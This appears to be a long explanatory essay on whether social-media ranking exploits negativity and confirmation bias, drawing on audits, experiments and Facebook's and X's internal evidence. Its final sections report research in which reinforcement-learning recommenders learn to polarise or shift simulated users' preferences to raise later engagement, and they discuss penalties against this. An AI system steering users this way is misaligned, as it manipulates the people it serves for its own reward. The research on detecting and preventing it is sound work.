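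The available figures give little sign that the effects of changing a ranking algorithm build up over time, although the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team calls them permanent and "potentially compounding". Piccardi and colleagues found a shift of about two degrees after one week, while Stray and colleagues found 1.5 degrees after several months. These studies changed different things and measured slightly different feelings. Piccardi's participants had also agreed to use X only through the website, where the extension worked, while participants in the longer study could still use the normal feed on their phones, which probably weakened the effect. But if the effect had doubled every month, or even grown steadily each week, phone use would hardly have hidden it.

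These experiments may also miss the larger part of the effect because they change only what a few readers see. Suppose the people who write about our user's council have learned that angry posts reach more people. If researchers give her a chronological feed, she still reads those angry posts, but in a different order. If the platform changed the ranking for everyone, the writers might change what they wrote. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers say they respond to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture.

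This argument is plausible, but it doesn't by itself make a null result evidence of harm. Nobody has measured how much larger the effect would be if people adapted what they post, and some might adapt in unwelcome ways, such as imitating compassion to score well with a classifier. Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely offer a partial check, because they remove both the ranking and its influence on what people write. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Because deactivation also removed everything else on Facebook, the result gives only a rough upper limit on how much ranking contributed to polarisation among those users.

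Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building feeds that Bluesky users will be able to choose. These could show whether people keep such a feed when they aren't being paid to take part in a study. They would be less useful for measuring effects on attitudes, because people who choose a conciliatory feed are likely to differ from those who don't.

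## How much of the effect could be an artefact of measurement

When an audit finds a feed full of angry complaints about the council, the ranking is only one possible cause. Our user may have gone looking for complaints. A few loud neighbours may have made them popular, local writers may be producing more of them, or the software may be labelling jokes as anger. Some of these would make the ranking look more biased than it is, while others would hide part of its effect.

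### Users' own choices

The long dispute about YouTube is mostly about whether people watch extreme videos because of their own preferences or because of the recommender. An account that just follows recommendations should end up with milder videos than people do if their preferences are responsible, and more extreme ones if the recommender is.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested the recommender with 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated browsers that imitate users. Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 political videos, all from one of five positions ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded its homepage and had it follow "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

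The homepages matched the accounts' politics. The top video was very right-wing for 65.5 per cent of the very right-wing accounts, and very left-wing for 58 per cent of the very left-wing ones. Across the first eight videos, the figures fell to 48 and 33.6 per cent.

The trails are weaker evidence that recommendations become more extreme. The preprint *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) reported that recommendations led users to "increasingly radical content", but the published version says that the increases in extremity were not meaningful. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of matching videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts, and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones. Very right-wing accounts saw 70 per cent more very right-wing videos after one step than at the start of the trail, but only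 37 per cent more after 20 steps.

The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic did rise, from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, before declining. About 36 per cent of the accounts received at least one such recommendation. These figures are consistent, because a 2 per cent chance at each of 20 independent steps gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰).

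The sock puppets always followed the recommendations, and Haroon and colleagues had no data on what real people click. If most viewers ignore such recommendations, the audit overstates what they end up watching.

### How a counterfactual bot works

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used 120-video viewing records from a panel of American desktop users, covering October 2021 to December 2022. For each record, four bots, each with its own YouTube account, watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

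After that, one bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped imitating her. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers scored every video for partisanship and calculated:

choice = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

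In a hypothetical example, if the person's second 60 videos average 0.16 and the bot's average 0.09, the method attributes the 0.07 difference to her choices. If the bot's videos averaged 0.20 instead, the recommender would be pushing towards more partisan material than she watched.

The researchers did this for 125 records, most of them from people who watched far-right videos. On average, all three kinds of recommendation-following bot ended up with less partisan videos than the person did. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so twenty more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation in partisanship. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news. An experiment on far-left viewers gave similar results.

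They also tested how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. When bots switched from a far-right viewer's videos to a moderate viewer's, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans. It found no general trend towards more radical videos as a session went on, and people who watched radical videos tended to visit similar material on other sites. But according to Haroon and colleagues' preprint, 8.5 per cent of the views of extreme videos in those records came from the homepage and 31.8 per cent from video recommendations. Together these make up about two-fifths of the views, which is a substantial share even if some of those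 viewers would have found the videos anyway.

### Two baselines for one recommender

The two audits conflict less than it seems, because they compare recommendations with different things. In Haroon and colleagues' data, the slant of the first eight homepage videos rose by 0.36 for each one-unit increase in the slant of the videos the account had watched. If a neutral history leads to a neutral homepage, an account that had watched videos with a slant of 0.8 would get a homepage with a slant of about 0.29. That homepage is 0.29 more slanted than a neutral one but 0.51 less slanted than what the account had watched. Both studies are consistent with a recommender that shows people videos matching their politics but less slanted than the ones they already watch.

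Counterfactual bots have a weakness, because the real people they are compared with also saw recommendations. If three of the 30 videos in a person's sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random will choose one of them 10 per cent of the time, while a keen far-right viewer may choose one every time. The method attributes that whole difference to the viewer, although she might never have found those videos without the sidebar. It tests whether blindly following recommendations leads to more extreme viewing than people's actual habits, but not what people would watch if YouTube had no recommendations, so it could miss part of the recommender's effect.

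Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits. Their data exclude phones, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The results also apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and said the change had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. Nobody can rerun the experiment on the older system, so the study can't refute claims about what YouTube did before the change.

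### Later audits

Audits of other feeds also find little sign of a steady slide. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from short videos about the South China Sea and a Taiwanese election. After the first step, the recommendations shifted away from these topics and towards entertainment.

TikTok's For You feed gives users little choice over what they see. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 week-long tests with automated accounts. Partisan accounts first watched up to 400 videos aligned with one party, then watched whatever TikTok recommended. Political recommendations rose sharply after this training, then declined over the week but stayed above the level of untrained accounts.

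In Ibrahim and colleagues' study of TikTok, Republican bot accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than Democratic ones did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content from the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats. The bots followed the same procedure for both parties, so their behaviour is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers also built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on visible engagement, such as likes, comments and plays. The models predicted a much smaller skew than the real one. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether the rest of the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

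The direction of a party skew is less certain on YouTube. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a tilt to the right, since even accounts trained on equal amounts of very left-wing and very right-wing video received mostly right-leaning recommendations. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots and found a tilt to the left. The studies set up their accounts and classified videos differently, so at least one tilt may be an artefact.

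### A loud minority

A feed can also fill with one-sided posts when most users don't particularly like them. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a platform that ranks news by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a "highlight", such as a like or a share, adds a further η, a weight the platform chooses. In the model, people highlight only items close to their own view, and those with extreme views are more likely to highlight items.

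Consider a town where 80 per cent of people are moderate about the council, 10 per cent strongly oppose it and 10 per cent strongly support it. Three posts about the bridge each get 300 readers in those proportions, so each has 240 moderate readers and 30 from each of the committed groups. Moderates share 2.5 per cent of the balanced posts they read. Committed people share half of the posts that take their side, and nobody shares anything else. With these invented figures, the scores are:

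| | Balanced report | Attack on the council | Defence of the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Shares | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Popularity if η = 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Popularity if η = 1 | 306 | 315 | 315 |
| Popularity if η = 20 | 420 | 600 | 600 |

When shares have a high weight, the balanced report comes last, although it suits four-fifths of the town. The next visitors see the two one-sided posts at the top. People tend to click on whatever is near the top, so moderates start clicking on these posts too. A researcher who looked only at the clicks could conclude that the whole town prefers one-sided posts.

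In the full model, the number of clicks that items with position y eventually receive is approximately proportional to:

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) describes how common such items are, and μ(y) is the rate at which people would highlight them if ranking played no part. When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of items, which clusters around the truth. As η grows, clicks increasingly follow the highlights, which cluster on either side of the truth. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between clicked items and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, in the model's units, and increased the model's measure of polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8.

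The model assumes that most people prefer to click on items from their own side and that nobody highlights an item far from their own view. These are shared biases that resemble confirmation bias, but the model doesn't require a general taste for extreme content. Germano and colleagues point out that if highlights had no weight, one person's highlighting wouldn't affect what anyone else saw.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. In the 2015 Facebook study by Bakshy and colleagues, shares of political and other serious news came disproportionately from the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. Germano and colleagues argue that if Facebook simply had more users at the extremes, both kinds of content should show the pattern. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Those people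 saw more from moderate news sources and clicked on partisan news less, as the model would predict. They also spent less time on Facebook.

A vocal minority inflates estimates of how widespread a bias is, although the one-sided posts do exist. Total engagement is a particularly poor guide to what most people like. On TikTok, videos attacking a party had more likes and views on average than videos praising one. When Ibrahim and colleagues divided engagement by views, the rates for the two kinds of video were mostly similar, though videos praising a party drew more comments per view.

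There is some evidence that negativity bias extends beyond a loud minority. In the 17-country study of bodily reactions to news, about three in five people reacted more strongly to negative stories, and the study measured sweating, which doesn't depend on how often someone posts. The Upworthy headline tests are less decisive. A negative word raised clicks by 2.3 per cent on average, but the average would be the same if a tenth of visitors were 23 per cent more likely to click and the rest were unaffected. The evidence on hostile political posts comes largely from shares, so a loud minority is a more plausible explanation there.

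### What the chronological feed already contains

The supply of posts can also change, which affects comparisons with a chronological feed. Rozado and colleagues (2022) found that news headlines had grown more negative. Brady and colleagues (2021) found that Twitter users learned to express more outrage when others rewarded it with likes and shares. If ranking brings angry posts more readers, the people who write them also get more of these rewards.

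Suppose 20 per cent of the posts from accounts a user follows would be angry if no platform had ever ranked by engagement. The people she follows learn that anger gets attention, and the share rises to 26 per cent. The ranking system then selects from these and other posts, and 40 per cent of her feed is angry. An audit that compares her ranked feed with an unranked feed of the accounts she follows would report a difference of 14 percentage points, but the full effect of ranking is 20.

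If the authors had become angrier for some other reason, such as a recession, the audit's 14 points would be correct. A researcher who compared her current feed with an old one would report 20 points and overstate the effect. So a change in supply can hide the effect of ranking in one kind of study and inflate it in another. The trend in headlines can't show which has happened, because editors may be responding to social media, to events or to their competitors.

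Germano and colleagues found in survey data from Italy and the United States that, after Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions in 2018, people who relied on the internet for political information became more extreme relative to people who didn't. But newspapers and television also take stories from social media. If Facebook's change affected them too, it would also have affected the comparison group, and the estimate would be too low. On the other hand, both countries held national elections in 2018, which may have affected heavy internet users more for reasons unrelated to ranking.

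A chronological feed also gives more space to accounts that post more often, so a news outlet with 40 posts a day gets 40 times as much space as a friend with one. Comparing a ranked feed with this baseline will understate how much gloom the ranking adds if the frequent posters are gloomier than the rest, and overstate it if they are more cheerful. Ranked feeds also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so part of any difference may come from which posts the platform considered rather than how it ordered them.

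A similar confusion arises when studies measure the effect of a whole feed. Germano and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Braghieri and colleagues, which attributes 82 per cent of the polarisation in news consumption on Facebook to exposure to the feed. A feed also depends on whom people follow and what those accounts share, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of ranking alone.

### What counts as negative

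All of these comparisons depend on labels. Consider this invented post: "Another triumph for our brilliant council: a pretty new bridge, for only twice the price." Different methods could easily disagree about it:

| Method | Likely label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Positive | It finds "triumph", "brilliant" and "pretty", and no negative words |
| Reader asked what the author feels | Negative | She recognises the sarcasm |
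| Reader asked how the post makes her feel | Positive | She dislikes the council and enjoys the joke |
| Language model | Probably negative | It can use the whole sentence, but it may miss sarcasm that depends on local knowledge |

Both answers from readers are correct because they answer different questions. So a study of what authors express and a study of what readers feel could reach different conclusions about the same feed.

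Random labelling errors make differences between feeds look smaller. Suppose 40 per cent of the posts in a ranked feed are truly negative, compared with 30 per cent in a chronological one, and 15 per cent of both negative and non-negative posts are mislabelled. The measured shares will be 43 and 36 per cent, so a true gap of 10 points will appear as 7.

Measurement errors that vary by topic can make one feed look more negative than another even when neither contains any negative posts. For example, a word list might wrongly label 20 per cent of political posts as negative, because they mention wars and crime, but only 5 per cent of other posts. If politics makes up 10 per cent of the chronological feed and 30 per cent of the ranked one, the measured negative shares will be 6.5 and 9.5 per cent. The ranked feed will appear about 46 per cent more negative only because it contains more politics.

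Relabelling the Upworthy headlines confirmed the result for negative language but not the one for positive language. Differences in labelling may also partly explain why Rathje and colleagues disagree with Talaga and colleagues about whether negative news posts get more shares, since the first group counted words and the second used a language model.

Labels for political slant cause similar trouble. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video from a channel the same score, so a partisan channel's video about gardening would count as partisan. They had no score at all for 20 per cent of videos, although they report repeating the analysis with estimated scores. Haroon and colleagues scored individual videos by looking at who tweeted them. They counted the well-known left-wing and right-wing accounts that these people followed, L and R, and calculated:

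slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who tweeted a video followed 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, the video's slant would be 0.5. This avoids the gardening problem, but a left-wing video that conservatives shared to mock it would be scored as right-wing.

### What survives all four objections

The extra anger in Twitter's ranked feed in February 2023 is unlikely to be an artefact of measurement. The comparison accounted for whom people followed, and readers and GPT-4 labelled posts similarly. If authors had already learned to write angrier posts, the true effect would be larger than the measured one. A loud minority might be why Twitter's system selected those posts, but the feed would still have contained the extra anger.

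On confirmation bias, the best-supported finding is that recommendations on YouTube and TikTok respond to the politics of what an account has watched. Ro'ee Levy's experiment with news subscriptions on Facebook is consistent with this. There is much weaker evidence that recommendations move people steadily towards extremes, or further than their own choices would take them.

The four objections weaken more seriously the inference that a skewed feed reveals a bias most users share. A platform could test this inference by training its ranking model twice, once on all recorded engagement and once on data that weights every user equally. If the second model ranked far fewer angry posts highly, the most active users would be responsible for much of the anger in the first model's feed. If both models ranked as many angry posts highly, the bias would have to be more widely shared.

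## Whether the effect is intended or emergent

Whether an effect is intended, foreseen or emergent depends on what people at the company wanted and knew, which can't be determined from the feed alone. Facebook is the best-documented case because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large collection of its internal documents in 2021. The evidence about X comes mostly from one former executive's account.

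### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would show more posts from friends and family. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said Facebook had until then ranked posts by signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. It would now also predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends, and rank those higher. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

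The company had a second reason, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on the leaked documents. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video.

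Facebook measured its progress in points for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Four significant comments therefore earned more points than a hundred likes, even if the comments were insults. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people were connected.

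By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. In tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. One memo reported that users found posts shared by close contacts more meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Improved engagement alongside falling satisfaction is what one would expect if the ranking exploited a bias, although the reported survey results don't show which posts people disliked.

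In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of the year, so he had a reason to find fault with the new system. A report by two Facebook researchers in April 2019 is stronger evidence. The social media team of one Polish party told them that it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

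Hagey and Horwitz quote no document suggesting that anyone at Facebook wanted an angrier feed. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, suspected that the change was secretly meant to limit the spread of conservative videos. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together but had become too complex to understand how the change might backfire. On this evidence, the extra anger was at first an emergent effect.

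### When managers knew

After Peretti's email, a team of data scientists at Facebook wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In April 2019 another data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Staff later focused on a part of the algorithm called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In the spring of 2020 Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information, after tests showed that doing so slowed the spread of false content.

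Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other topics. In her account of the meeting, he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook waited until August 2021 to announce that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that on sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

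The effect was foreseen by April 2020 at the latest. Zuckerberg had heard the argument and kept the reward for most topics because he cared more about MSI. That differs from wanting the anger, since someone who wanted it would have objected even to a fix that left MSI unchanged, and according to Stepanov, Zuckerberg would have accepted one.

A critic could reply that if comments rose because posts made people angry, then anger was how the change worked, not just a by-product. A manager who knew this and still insisted on the comments couldn't easily disown the anger. How far this applies depends on how many of the extra comments came from arguments, a figure the published documents don't include.

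### The angry reaction

Facebook's weighting of emoji reactions is a smaller, clearer case. In 2017, the company began to count each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarises a Washington Post report on the leaked documents, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger response.

Many readers came away believing that Facebook had singled out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the way the Post presented the story, and points out that all five reactions began with the same weight. It reconstructs the later changes from details further down in the same report:

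| Reaction | 2017 | 2018 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Love, sad | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Haha, wow | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The angry reaction never had a higher weight than the love reaction, and from 2018 it had a lower one. But even equal weights can favour some kinds of post, because some collect more reactions than others. One staff member had asked whether counting each reaction as five likes would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. When another employee warned of extra spam and clickbait, a colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

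Facebook's first attempts at a remedy partly failed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The company could halve the score of a post its systems considered bad, but some posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

When Facebook cut the weight on the "Angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. A ranking exploits a bias only if the system's objective gains by it, and here it apparently gained nothing. Facebook seems to have spent three years defending, or at least tolerating, a weight that did not increase activity. This result may not extend to comments. "Angry" was the least used of the five reactions, and a comment carried six times the weight of any of them, so removing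 a reward for angry comments could have affected activity quite differently.

In 2017 a few employees thought the reaction weights might have this effect, and by 2019 the company had measured it. Foreseeing possible harm is weaker than knowing that it happens, but it usually obliges a company to investigate, and confirming the effect took about two years.

### The 2018 slide and Facebook's replies

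The most quoted evidence of what Facebook knew is a slide from 2018. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that the slide, shown to senior executives, read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." According to the slide, the algorithms, if left unchecked, would show people ever more divisive content to gain their attention and time.

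The slide is good evidence that some employees believed this and told their superiors, but weak evidence that they were right, since the public has seen the conclusion without the analysis behind it. The same article cites a 2016 presentation about German political groups, in which a Facebook researcher found that 64 per cent of people who joined extremist groups did so through the company's recommendation tools. This supports the presentation's point that extremist groups grew because of the tools. It does not show that the recommender favoured extremism, because the article gives no figure for other groups, and the share could have been the same for groups of every kind.

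Executives turned down proposed remedies for several reasons, only one of which was engagement. Common Ground, a team working on polarisation, described some of its own ideas as "antigrowth". Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, reportedly called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". He and others also worried that some changes would fall mainly on conservative publishers. One proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the influence of hyperactive users, who were more partisan than average. Under Facebook's metrics, a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had more influence than one who did so with 15. Zuckerberg approved the proposal but cut its weighting by 80 per cent.

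In September 2018 managers told News Feed staff that priorities were moving from "societal good" to "individual value". If users routinely wanted to see hostile posts about groups they disliked, Facebook would leave those posts alone unless they broke a specific rule. This amounts to a defence from revealed preference, since the company inferred what people wanted from what they viewed.

Facebook answered the 2020 article the next day. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Rosen (2020) writes that the Journal picked out a few rejected projects and ignored dozens of changes the company did make, such as reducing clickbait and restricting which groups it recommended. He says some of these changes cost the company revenue. This is a fair objection to any claim that Facebook did nothing. But he also lists the 2018 News Feed change among the measures that reduced divisive news, although Facebook's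 researchers had reported in 2019 that political parties were turning negative because of it.

Both claims could be true. Suppose that before the change, ten of every hundred posts a user saw were news, and three of those ten were divisive. After the change, five were news, of which 2.5 on average were divisive. She would see fewer divisive posts, but their share of her news would rise from 30 to 50 per cent. A party's social media manager would notice that rise, even though a company counting views could report a fall in divisive posts.

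Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from the autumn of 2021, argues more broadly that Facebook can't be the main cause of American polarisation. Polarisation in the US began decades before social media, and it has fallen in some countries where many people use Facebook. That is a reasonable answer to claims about society as a whole, but it doesn't tell us much about whether the 2018 change made feeds angrier. On that point, the memo concedes that people became more likely to come across posts by a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It also states that Facebook does not profit from polarisation. The experiments with alternative rankings give that claim some support, although Stepanov's account of her meeting suggests that in 2020 the company wasn't willing to rely on it.

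### X and the angry reply

Epstein and colleagues found that X's feed clashed weakly with the values of its Democratic users, and they attribute this to the heavy weight X gives to replies. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, describes the problem as a mistake, which would make the effect emergent. He told Stanford HAI that people sometimes engage because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and that platforms misread both as a wish for more.

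According to 404 Media, Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, responded to the study in August 2026 by saying that its finding was out of date. He said the company had been "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", and that the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts that attract attention by making people angry). The month before, he said, X had given predicted replies a "15x boost" on posts by a user's friends, which had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

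If Bier is right about what the company knew, it had come to foresee the effect before July 2026, but he didn't say how long before. The timing matters because a company that corrects a side effect in July after learning of it in June has behaved quite well, which isn't true of one that had known since 2023.

He had explained the change differently in his announcement of 13 July, quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). He called it a "small tweak" and wrote that the algorithm had been missing data on which users follow each other, so people's replies had filled up with strangers and felt like a battleground. The quoted passage doesn't mention a reward for angry replies. The tweak may have had both purposes, or X may have noticed the fall in ragebait afterwards. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social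 networks once understood* (2026) adds that code X had published in May already contained tools for using mutual follows, so it isn't clear what had been missing.

Nobody outside X appears to have checked the claimed reduction. The study by Epstein and colleagues can't be used to check it, because its data come from September and October 2024, almost two years before the change. X has not published a definition of ragebait or any before-and-after figures. The size of the boost is also uncertain. In the weights that X released in August, the value of a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 for an original post by a mutual follower. That is a fourfold increase, but Bier may have meant the increase of 15 points.

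The other numbers he gave were small. Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back* reports that the test went live on a Friday and that X adopted the change late the following Monday. Replies rose by 3.15 per cent, original posts by 1.8 per cent and the reach of small accounts by 1.19 per cent. (He also told one user that people were sending double the usual number of posts and replies, which doesn't fit those figures unless it refers to a later day.)

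These results put some limits on the claim about ragebait. Suppose that responses to ragebait had made up 20 of every 100 replies, and that they fell by 90 per cent along with the posts, leaving 2. For the total to reach 103.15, all other replies would have had to rise from 80 to about 101, or by 26 per cent. If ragebait had drawn only 5 of every 100 replies, the rest would have had to rise by 8 per cent. Neither increase is impossible when friends suddenly become visible to one another, but a 90 per cent drop in ragebait should have caused a large and sudden shift in whom people reply to. X could publish the size of that shift without revealing anything about individual users.

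The change might help because raising the scores of friends' posts can push strangers' provocations out of sight without lowering their scores. But a user with few mutual followers would see little difference. And if our user's bitterest arguments about the council are with a neighbour who follows her back, the boost would show her more of his posts.

X went on changing the system. Mick, who reads its published code, found that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" kept growing after August. He also reports that once X labels a post as an insult aimed at a person, the For You feed stops showing it to people who don't follow the author. Rules like these are deliberate attempts to reduce hostility. A researcher who repeated the 2024 study now would measure the combined effect of all the changes and could not isolate what happened in July.

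### What courts and regulators have established

Executives' posts and leaked documents have not been challenged the way evidence is in court. Several proceedings in 2025 and 2026 tested evidence of what platforms knew, but mostly about compulsive use by young people.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. A company is usually negligent if it knew or should have known of a danger and failed to take reasonable care, whether or not it intended the harm. The verdict therefore concerns foreseeable harm to one person from the overall design of these services, including features such as endless scrolling, and does not establish what ranking by engagement contributed.

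In a filing that became public in November 2025, American school districts suing Meta alleged that the company had abandoned an internal study in 2020 after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Even if the districts are right, the study could not isolate the effect of ranking, because participants stopped using Facebook altogether.

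The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their design, including their recommender systems, whether or not anyone intended those risks. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and that the company had not properly assessed the harm it could do. The features it named included infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. TikTok can still reply before the Commission reaches a final decision. The Commission fined X €120 million in a final decision in December 2025, but that decision concerned X's paid verification marks, its register of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

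None of these proceedings established that a platform knew its ranking exploited negativity bias or confirmation bias. Facebook's documents and Bier's statement remain the best evidence on whether platforms knew this.

### When a system gains by changing people

So far, "intended" has referred to people's intentions. A different worry is that the software itself could come to aim at changing its users, even if no person does. Software has no wishes in the ordinary sense, so here a system "aims at" an effect if its training kept a behaviour because it produces that effect.

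A model that only predicts the next action can't aim at changing anyone in this sense, because what today's posts do to our user next month has no influence on today's order. Reinforcement learning is different. It trains a system to choose actions that maximise a total of rewards over time, usually written as:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, such as 1 for an engagement and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is zero, only the immediate reward counts, but if it is close to 1, it can be worth giving up some engagement now to get more later.

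Suppose our user engages with 40 per cent of posts on mixed subjects and 30 per cent of attacks on the council. Ten attacks in a row would make her so angry about the council that from then on she would engage with 60 per cent of them. Over 100 posts, the mixed feed would bring 40 engagements. Ten attacks at 30 per cent followed by 90 at 60 per cent would bring 57. A system that ranks by the next action would never find this out, because at every step the mixed post looks better. Adding up the discounted rewards over an endless feed, and leaving out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that both strategies share, gives:

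mixed feed: 0.4

attacks: 0.3 × (1 − γ¹⁰) + 0.6 × γ¹⁰ = 0.3 + 0.3γ¹⁰

The attacks win when γ¹⁰ is greater than 1/3, which means γ is above about 0.90. If engineers set γ that high in order to value the long term, the attacks would win even if nobody had put anger into the objective.

A system can also change people without being rewarded for it. If she had engaged with 45 per cent of attacks from the beginning, the next-action system would also have shown them to her, and she would have become just as angry. Whether the system is rewarded for the change still matters to engineers, because one that is will tend to find new ways to cause it when they block one.

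### What the simulations found

Three lines of research have produced this behaviour in simulations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a reinforcement-learning recommender of political posts. It consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because polarised users were easier to satisfy later. They call this user tampering. The strategy is the same as in the council example, except that the system learned it by trial and error.

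Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also found that recommenders trained on long-run engagement could push simulated users towards preferences that were easier to serve. They mainly aimed to predict such shifts before deployment. Their method learns from past records how people's preferences moved under earlier rankings and estimates how they would move under a new one. Engineers can then penalise a ranking if it moves preferences far from a baseline, such as where they would have gone without the recommender. In the simulations, the penalty prevented much of the unwanted shift while the system still generated engagement.

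The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Preferences often change for good reasons, and a reader who discovers opera through a recommender hasn't been harmed. Penalizing every change would preserve whatever people liked when they signed up, including any one-sidedness they already had.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that the problem can arise even when each model is trained to maximise only its immediate reward. In their test, modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, one action gave a larger immediate reward but made the next step worse. A short-sighted learner should take that action every time. They then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and copies of the best performers periodically replace the worst. In some settings the learners now gave up the larger immediate reward, because the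 outer process compared results over longer periods and so favoured copies that had improved their own later rewards. Adding population-based training to a simulated news recommender also led to larger changes in the users.

Companies already have an outer process of this kind. Suppose a platform tests two versions of its feed on separate groups of users for a month and keeps whichever gets more engagement. A version that happened to make its users angrier in the first week would get more engagement from them over the next three. Neither model would have a long-run objective, but repeated testing could select for one. Krueger and colleagues proposed swapping learners between environments during training, so that no learner benefits from changes it has made. A platform could similarly rotate users between the two versions, but this would also make genuine long-term benefits harder to see.

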